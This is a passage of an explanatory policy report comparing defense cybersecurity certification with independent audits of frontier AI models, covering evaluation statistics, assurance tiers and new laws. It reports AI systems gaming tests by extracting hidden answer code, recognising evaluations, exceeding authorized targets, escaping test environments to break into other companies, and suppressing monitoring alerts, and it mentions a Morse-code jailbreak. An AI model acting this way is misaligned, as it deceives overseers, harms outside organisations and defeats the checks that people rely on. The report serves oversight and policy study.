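*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests could not rule out a given harmful capability. One of its examples was a system that gave bomb-making instructions if the user asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after the system's release.

A clean result can still be good evidence, depending on how rare the harmful behavior is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how strong that evidence is. Suppose a risky model gives a harmful answer with probability *p*, and a safer one with probability *p*/2. The chance of *n* harmless answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ for the risky model and (1 − *p*/2)ⁿ for the safer one. Dividing the second by the first shows how strongly a clean result favors the safer model.

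The table applies this to a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set. The last column gives the number of prompts at which a clean result would be ten times as likely from the safer model as from the less safe one.

| Harmful answers from the risky model | Harmful answers from the safer model | How many times as likely a clean result is from the safer model | Prompts needed for a factor of ten |
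|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 14 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1.3 | About 4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1.003 | About 460,000 |

Kaur works for the research arm of a security vendor, but the arithmetic is simple enough for anyone to check. It assumes the prompts are roughly independent, so hundreds of rewordings of one question would count for much less.

A more skillful test can provide stronger evidence than a longer one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team gets a harmful result from a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and from a safe one 10 percent of the time. A single failure is then nine times as likely with the safe model as with the dangerous one. Evaluators could estimate the 90 percent figure by practicing on a model known to have the ability, but for something as dangerous as making a pathogen, they may have no suitable model.

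A model's success on a dangerous task is easier to interpret than a failure. If evaluators can reproduce the success, the model has the ability, however many earlier attempts failed. Testing a security control differs because a single failure is enough to show that the control is inadequate.

### What if the model recognizes the test?

An AI model might behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a login server works the same way whether or not an assessor is watching. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would have rated the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In each family of commercial models, the newest did best.

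These scores also have an elicitation problem. A set of questions that worked well for one model could work poorly for another. The results also depended on which company's model had written the real-use transcripts.

A model that recognizes a test could deliberately do badly, or behave better than it would with real users, but recognizing the test does not prove that it does either. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave harmful requests to 35 openly available models and changed only the description of the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the original requests. They complied with 13.2 percent when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2 percent when told that the situation was real.

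If the models had behaved well only for the examiner, they should have complied with more requests when the prompt said the situation was real. A model's skill at spotting tests was strongly related to how it responded to such changes in framing, but of the 15 links the researchers checked between measures of awareness, this was the only reliable one. They concluded that no single awareness score can show how safely a model will behave in real use. Most of these models were much smaller than frontier models, and the experiment tested whether they refused requests, not whether they hid abilities.

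Evaluators cannot rely on a model to say when it has noticed a test. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

Security assessors can be deceived too, though by people, as prosecutors allege in the FedRAMP case. An assessor who distrusts a demonstration can usually inspect the settings, but there is not yet a reliable way to list what a model can do by inspecting its internal workings.

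### Would two assessors agree?

The Inspector General's auditors watched DIBCAC at work and agreed with more than 99 percent of its findings. AI test results can vary far more, even when one organization produces them all.

In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both results on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 percent with the second harness, well above its best result with the standard one.

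Many reports then compared the 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says TNW made this mistake in its own coverage. The like-for-like comparison was 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent, still a very large improvement.

The gap comes from the harnesses rather than the assessors, since two laboratories using the same harness would probably get similar scores. ARC Prize treats the results as answers to two different questions. A customer comparing companies needs scores from the standard harness, but a government worried about misuse should give more weight to the higher score, because a determined attacker would use whatever setup worked best.

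Scoring rules can matter just as much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, again measured by how long a skilled person would need. While testing GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) reported three estimates:

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated task length | 95 percent confidence interval |
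|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. Counting all cheating as failure would make assessors agree, but the number they agreed on could be too low, because finding hidden code takes skill, though not the skill the task was supposed to measure.

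METR still judged that the model would not allow AI research to be fully automated, based partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities. This is a reasonable way to handle a failed measurement, but another expert could weigh the same evidence differently. Experts are much less likely to disagree about whether a login setting is correct.

Tests of how a model chooses to behave can also conflict. OpenAI reported that, when given a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did. AISI then found that Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The tests were different, so both results may be correct. A buyer who saw only one result would misjudge how consistently Astra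 stayed within its limits.

### Does the tested model stay the same?

Checking whether a model has changed since it was tested is easier than checking a machine shop's network. The developer can show that the model's files are the same, while the network can develop new weaknesses in six months without anyone noticing.

A capability result can go out of date even if the developer does nothing, because unchanged model files can become more useful. Astra was the same model in both harnesses, so anyone who had tested it only with the first would have underestimated what it could do with the second. AISI also points out that abilities that are too expensive to use today may become affordable as token prices fall.

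A certificate would also have to specify which version it covered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Testing Fable with those safeguards on would reveal little about what a thief could do with the underlying model.

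Evaluators sometimes carry an earlier conclusion over to an updated model. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it considered a low-risk step beyond GPT-5. It saw no risk-critical changes in the model's design, training incentives or access to tools. This resembles FedRAMP's treatment of significant changes, except that METR also took a new measurement, which fitted the existing trend.

CMMC requires companies to analyze the security effects of a change before they make it. The Pentagon's guide gives the example of a new browser plug-in, which a specialist can test before the company installs it. An AI developer can't predict as reliably how another month of training will change a model's abilities, so it would usually have to test the model again.

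Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, a finding about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks could expire when a new harness raises its score by more than an agreed amount. This approach would suit AI better than CMMC's three-year certificate if someone kept running the test.

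### Security certificates leave doubts too

The comparison so far is somewhat too favorable to CMMC because it compares a narrow question about logins with a broad one about pathogens. The equally broad security question is whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the shop's drawings, which an assessor cannot determine by checking logins.

A shop can even meet the login requirement with a fairly weak safeguard. ND-ISAC's *Multi-Factor Authentication*, guidance from a defense industry group, warns that some forms are less secure than others and recommends those that resist phishing. If the shop sends its codes by text message, a criminal could steal its drawings by phoning a machinist, pretending to be from the IT company and asking for the code.

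FedRAMP's older route and CMMC's top level include penetration tests, which are much closer to capability evaluations than checks of controls are. A team that fails to break in may have lacked time or skill, just as a model may fail a test because its testers wrote poor prompts. Officials still use the results, along with other evidence, to decide how much risk to accept.

Uncertainty alone is therefore a weak reason to reject outside assessment of AI. But the analogy is a better reason to copy the penetration test and the official's decision about risk than to copy the list of 110 requirements. Security experts can also learn from the thousands of ordinary break-ins that happen every year. AI evaluators could learn from a similar record of attempts to make pathogens, but nobody should want those attempts to happen.

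### What developers do can be checked like a control

Much of what makes an AI developer trustworthy is its conduct, which an assessor can check in much the same way as login controls. The clearest example is how the developer protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An assessor could ask whether the developer has listed everyone who can copy the weights, requires each of them to log in with a second factor, logs every access and has someone review the logs. A C3PAO would ask nearly the same questions about a server that holds a defense contractor's technical drawings.

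Auditors can check test procedures in a similar way. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, answers to a questionnaire, and access to the model's raw reasoning. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could confirm that METR had received the promised versions and that the answers were accurate.

METR took some comfort from OpenAI's practices, including its monitoring of models used inside the company and its decision not to train against the model's written reasoning. METR feared that such training would teach a model to conceal its intentions. But it also wrote that outsiders need deep access to internal systems, which traditional pre-release evaluations do not provide, to confirm that future models are not simply getting better at evading the monitoring.

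An accreditation body could also check an evaluator's independence by reading its contract with the developer. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. The accreditation body could refuse to recognize evaluations done on such terms.

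None of this would make a weak test informative. A developer could protect its weights, follow its published protocol exactly and give the evaluators everything it had promised, while using a harness that discarded the model's plans after every step. Assessors could honestly mark every item as met, and the test could still miss the model's most dangerous ability.

### Which claims can be certified?

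An outside body should certify only what it can check against a written rule. It should report a model's abilities as measurements and state the conditions under which they were taken. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends stating the choices made in the test and showing how performance changes with computing power instead of giving one score. Questions that fit neither category need experts who explain their reasoning.

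| Claim | How to treat it | What an outsider should report |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved staff can copy the model's weights | Certify | Met or not met, based on access lists, logs and attempted access |
| The developer followed its stated test protocol | Certify | Met or not met, with any departures from the protocol |
| A named official approved the release after seeing the results | Certify | Met or not met, with the date and the results the official saw |
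| The model can complete long cybersecurity tasks | Measure | Scores at several computing budgets, the harness and the rule on cheating |
| The model helps novices with laboratory work | Measure | The size of the effect, its uncertainty, and who used which model |
| The safeguards rarely fail | Measure | The number of independent attempts and the failure rate they can rule out |
| The testers tried as hard as a real attacker would | Judge | The attacker they had in mind and what they did not try |
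| An earlier result still applies to an updated model | Judge | What changed and why it should not matter |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Judge | Who decided, on what evidence and with what disagreement |

Developers already present some of their most important conclusions as judgments. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judges that the model would give "limited" help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, and says that this is uncertain. If an outside body converted such a judgment into a pass, the result would omit the uncertainty without adding any evidence.

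An assessor could certify the work behind a judgment about what an AI model can do, for example by confirming that a qualified team tested the stated version, spent the agreed budget and published every result, including unfavorable ones. Readers could then trust that the team ran the tests as described, but they would still need an expert's opinion on whether those tests were good enough.

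## Matching the depth of checking to risk for frontier AI models

A government that wanted outsiders to check AI developers would have to decide how much checking each developer needs. It would have to choose the depth of the test before it knew what a new model could do, whereas the Army knows what is in its own drawings.

### What could put a model in a higher tier?

The simplest trigger is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, although the developer can argue otherwise. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, which gives evaluators time to prepare. But a better harness or a larger token budget can make a model much more capable without extra training.

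Illinois' Senate Bill 315 requires a frontier developer to have an annual audit if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Revenue is easy to verify, and the threshold spares companies that could not afford an auditor. However, a start-up with a dangerous model and few customers would not need an audit.

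Brundage and colleagues suggest putting a company in the top group if, within the past year, it had produced a system less than three months behind the best at the time. Unlike a fixed compute limit, this rule would not go out of date as the technology advances, but it only compares developers with one another. If all the leading models became dangerous, a company six months behind might have a dangerous model too.

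An evaluator could screen every new model with a short set of standard tasks and send only the high scorers for longer testing. The screen would be most likely to miss abilities that take skill and time to bring out, which are the abilities the longer test is meant to find.

Developers already sort their own models by risk. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the top cybersecurity level in its framework. This kind of claim is fairly credible, because a developer has little reason to exaggerate a danger that will bring it extra restrictions. A claim that a model falls below a threshold deserves more doubt, because it saves the developer time and money.

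| Trigger | When the answer is available | Dangerous model it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | An efficiently trained model, or one with a much better harness |
| Revenue | After the financial year | A start-up's model |
| Distance behind the best models | After comparing models | One from a company slightly too far behind |
| Screening test | During or after training | One whose abilities are hard to bring out |
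| Developer's own threshold | When the developer has finished testing | One that the developer tested poorly or described too favorably |

A government could combine these triggers by using compute to decide which models to screen, then moving a model into a higher tier if it scored high or its developer gave a warning. If neither the score nor the developer's statements could move a model to a lower tier, the developer would gain nothing by arguing that its model was harmless.

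The government would also need to assign the tier before the model's release. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The models involved were experimental, so a tier that took effect at release would have come too late.

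### Four levels of confidence

CMMC's levels determine which requirements a company must meet and who checks them. Brundage and colleagues base their four AI Assurance Levels on how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion, including whether the auditor would notice if the company were lying. The Pentagon similarly labels its confidence in contractors' scores as Low, Medium or High.

| Level | Typical length and estimated cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss |
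|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model through an interface, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, practices that differ from the documents, and deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, decision records and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs and problems in areas the auditor did not sample |
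| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full, and any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring tools |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The computing hardware as well, with surprise inspections and several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet discovered |

The cost estimates are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought the third level might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027 if investment began soon.

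At the first level, an auditor accepts most of the developer's statements without checking them, so even outside testing can depend heavily on the developer's honesty. The auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second level, the auditor might repeat some of the developer's own tests and confirm that the developer followed its release procedure.

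### Who checks developers under existing laws and agreements

**Illinois.** A developer above the revenue limit must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send the report to state officials, according to a guide by the technology distributor Carahsoft. The attorney general can seek fines for violations.

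The audit's weakness is its standard. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the auditor checks compliance with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, and each developer writes its own framework. An AI developer might therefore pass by writing a framework that commits it to little, whereas a defense contractor can't choose which of the 110 requirements to meet. The state could prevent this by setting minimum contents for the framework and having auditors report on its quality.

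California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI, but neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). On September 9, 2026, California's governor approved Senate Bill 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1 and creates a voluntary framework in which independent verification organizations assess AI systems. A state agency oversees the framework, and the organizations must show that they have suitable expertise, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, the trade publication CIO Dive reported.

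California's design is nearly the reverse of Illinois's. It starts with rules for assessors and lets developers decide whether to request an assessment. A developer that expects a bad result can choose not to request one, and a developer that takes part presumably has some control over how much the assessor sees.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint experts to do it. It can ask for access to a model through an interface or for its source code. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As with DIBCAC, the company does not choose its assessor. But the Commission does not have to test every model, so the amount of outside checking depends on how often it uses this power.

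**The White House.** The heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that each company agreed to set up internal controls and a team to check them, use an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the findings. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a first committee meeting by the end of January.

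Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. A company could therefore satisfy the accord with a two-week review of one control or a two-year examination of everything. A bad result goes to the board, which must make sure the company fixes the problem, but the accord creates no legal penalty if the company doesn't.

A separate program lets the government examine models before release. President Trump ordered it in June 2026, and it is also voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each model, but the final order gave it only 30. Thirty days is enough for a short assessment at the first of the four levels but not for the second, which takes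 months. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about the government's secrecy. Developers cannot prepare for rules they cannot read, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government applies them evenly.

Section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization act could bring AI developers into CMMC itself. It directs the Pentagon to write a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it buys, then add the framework to its contract rules and to CMMC. The requirements would apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The framework is to cover risks such as tampering and theft of systems and data, according to the advocacy group ARI, which lobbied for the provision.

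According to AGORA's summary of the law, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, the Pentagon would set the tier and must weigh the requirements' costs against their benefits. If the Pentagon added the framework to CMMC during the suspension, developers would probably assess themselves.

Congress dealt with the models' behavior separately. Section 1533 of the same act sets up a team to create a standard way of assessing the models the Pentagon uses, according to ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. Separating the two makes sense because a contractor could protect a model perfectly and still supply one that behaves badly.

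### Few developers and few qualified auditors

Outside audits of the leading AI developers would cost far less in total than CMMC certification. If ten developers each had a $1 million audit every year, the total would be $10 million a year, while a single round of certificates for 80,000 defense contractors would cost at least $2.4 billion. A developer just above the Illinois limit would spend 0.2 percent of its revenue on the audit, a far lighter burden than certification is for a small contractor.

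CMMC needed thousands of assessments a year. AI auditing needs far fewer, but it requires people who can bring out a model's hidden abilities and developers willing to give them access. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A training course can teach someone to check login settings from a guide, but there is no settled guide for detecting a model's hidden abilities.

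Auditors with so few clients would also find it hard to stay independent. Brundage and colleagues report that in other fields, a firm's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An auditor that earned equal fees from six AI developers would get about 17 percent from each. It would need other kinds of clients, or regulators would have to accept a higher limit.

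Many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but would let other team members hold them if they disclosed it. This is a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce, although the judgment of a specialist who owns shares may decide the result even if someone else signs the report.

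OpenAI's recent agreements with four evaluators show how auditing and advising can mix. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will help analyze and debug models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers.

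Under a rule like CMMC's three-year ban on assessing former clients, Goodfire could not certify models it had recently helped debug. Such a rule would protect assessors' independence but might exclude some of the few people who know the models well.

In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI assessments, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, with the government approving its standards. The Cyber AB plays a similar role in CMMC, and its early failure to check who worked for the C3PAOs is a reason to give any equivalent body for AI enough staff from the start.

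### Containing the model during a test

A C3PAO has to protect its clients' information from intruders, and an AI evaluator may also have to keep the model from reaching systems outside the test environment. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. A small evaluator could probably make the same mistakes as these large developers.

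In October 2026, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. The practices include giving AI agents as little access as possible, allowing only approved network connections, and preparing ways to stop an agent quickly. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises evaluators to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

An accreditation body could require these practices before accrediting an evaluator, as DIBCAC checks a prospective C3PAO's own network. For example, an assessor could try to reach an unapproved website from inside the test environment and time how long the evaluator takes to shut down an agent. Passing would show that the evaluator could contain a model under those conditions, but a more capable model might find a way out that the assessor had not tried.

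Testing inside the developer's own systems would avoid sending a dangerous model elsewhere. OpenAI is giving its evaluators access to internal models, source code, training data and staff. But the evaluators must rely on the developer to contain the model, and the developer may be able to watch the tests and prepare its next model for them. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that hide the tests from the developer and the developer's secrets from the testers. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried this with special hardware, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

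### What a false safety statement costs

The False Claims Act covers only claims for federal money, so states need their own penalties for developers who make false safety statements to the public.

Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, lists misleading statements among the violations. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. If a false statement let it launch a successful product a week early, the fine might not deter it even if the developer were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be at least €15 million.

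Illinois also gives insiders less reason to come forward. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a whistleblower cannot sue on the state's behalf and collect a share of the money. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates, but the reports go to the company first. Many of the defense cases began with insiders, so rewarding them would probably do more to expose false AI safety statements than modestly raising the fines.

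Older laws can also apply to false statements. On November 16, 2026, the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI under state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The state wants civil penalties, changes to OpenAI's practices, and any profits from the alleged conduct.

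OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the state wins, OpenAI could lose far more in profits than it would pay for an Illinois fine.

The case may also make developers less candid. The attorney general cited OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. A developer that sees its disclosures used against it may investigate or publish less, much as a contractor may hesitate to correct an inflated score. Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which leaves them less choice about whether to disclose. States could also reduce the penalty for a company that reports a problem before anyone else finds it.

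### When does an update need a new test?

Illinois requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model, but developers and auditors have not agreed on what should count. Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on how large a change in ability should trigger recertification. FedRAMP's types of change could be adapted to AI like this:

| Change | Reasonable check |
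|---|---|
| The developer redesigns the app around the model | None |
| The same model gets a new harness, new tools or a larger token budget | Repeat the capability tests that the change could affect |
| The developer trains the model further | Repeat the tests for dangerous abilities and compare the results with the earlier version |
| The developer removes a safeguard for selected customers | Give the evaluator advance notice and verify who will get access |
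| The developer builds a new model | Do a full assessment, starting before wide use inside the company |

An emergency change that only restricts what people can do with a model should not have to wait for an evaluator's check, because delay would leave a known danger in place. The developer could block the misuse first and have the change checked afterward. If the developer retrained the model to refuse certain requests, the evaluator would still need to check whether the training had changed anything else.

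As with FedRAMP, the developer would be tempted to call a large change small. An evaluator could run the same short tests on the live model every week and require a longer assessment if a score rose by more than an agreed amount. This would catch some changes the developer failed to report, including ones it had not noticed.

### Releasing a model before fixing every problem

A grace period like CMMC's 180 days for minor gaps would be safe for some AI requirements. A developer could finish the written record of a test after release if the evaluator had seen the results. But it should not release a model capable of serious cyberattacks while its monitoring system is unfinished.

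Whether the developer can reverse the release matters as much as the size of the gap. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it if a repair fails. If the developer publishes the weights, other people can keep their copies, so it should fix every serious safety gap before publishing. Even a hosted model can do irreversible harm, for example by helping someone steal data on its first day.

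A workable rule would let a developer delay fixing a gap only if the gap could not itself lead to irreversible harm and the developer could limit or withdraw the model. An outsider should confirm the repair by a fixed date. Under the White House accord, companies are expected to fix the problems their auditors find, but the accord sets no deadline, so a company could leave a problem unfixed for a long time without clearly breaking its promise.

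### Who should get outside testing?

The best argument for testing every frontier model is that there are few of them and missing a dangerous one could be very harmful. Suppose developers produce 20 frontier models a year, four of them dangerous. Thoroughly testing a model costs $1 million and catches every dangerous one. A screen that costs $50,000 per model flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 20 percent of the others. These numbers are illustrative, but $1 million is close to the estimate for a second-level audit.

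| | Screen first | Test every model thoroughly |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests each year | 6.8 | 20 |
| Total cost each year | $7.8 million | $20 million |
| Dangerous models missed each year | 0.4 | 0 |

Screening saves $12.2 million a year but misses a dangerous model about every two and a half years. It is worthwhile only if the average missed model does less than about $30 million of damage. If the thorough test also missed one dangerous model in five, this break-even point would rise to about $38 million. One serious cyberattack could cost more than that, so screening would be hard to justify on cost alone.

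The main argument for tiers is that experts are scarce. If skilled evaluators could do only eight thorough tests a year, testing all 20 models would give each one 40 percent of the time it needed. Evaluators working that quickly might miss the abilities that take the most skill to bring out, so a dangerous model could pass. With a screen, they would have time to test the 6.8 flagged models thoroughly.

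A government can combine the two approaches by giving every frontier model a short outside test and the riskiest models a long one, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. For 20 models, the short tests would cost between $6 million and $12 million a year. CMMC can leave its lowest level to self-assessment because the Pentagon knows that companies at that level hold nothing very sensitive, but a frontier model in the lowest tier may be there only because nobody has found its dangerous abilities.

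Self-assessment with penalties has advantages over both kinds of outside testing. A developer can test a model every week during training, with its own experts and full access, without sending the weights to anyone. If the penalties for lying were severe enough and lies were likely to be detected, the developer would have good reason to report the results honestly. Developers could also release useful models without waiting for an auditor.

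However, a penalty for lying can't make a developer report something it doesn't know. California alleges that OpenAI didn't know its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it days later. A developer could also cause more damage than it could pay for, and raising the penalty above what it can pay would not deter it further. Self-assessment is safest for claims that an investigator can check later from records, such as whether the developer ran a promised test. It is least suitable for deciding whether a model could do irreversible harm, since an investigator might discover a mistake only after the harm was done.
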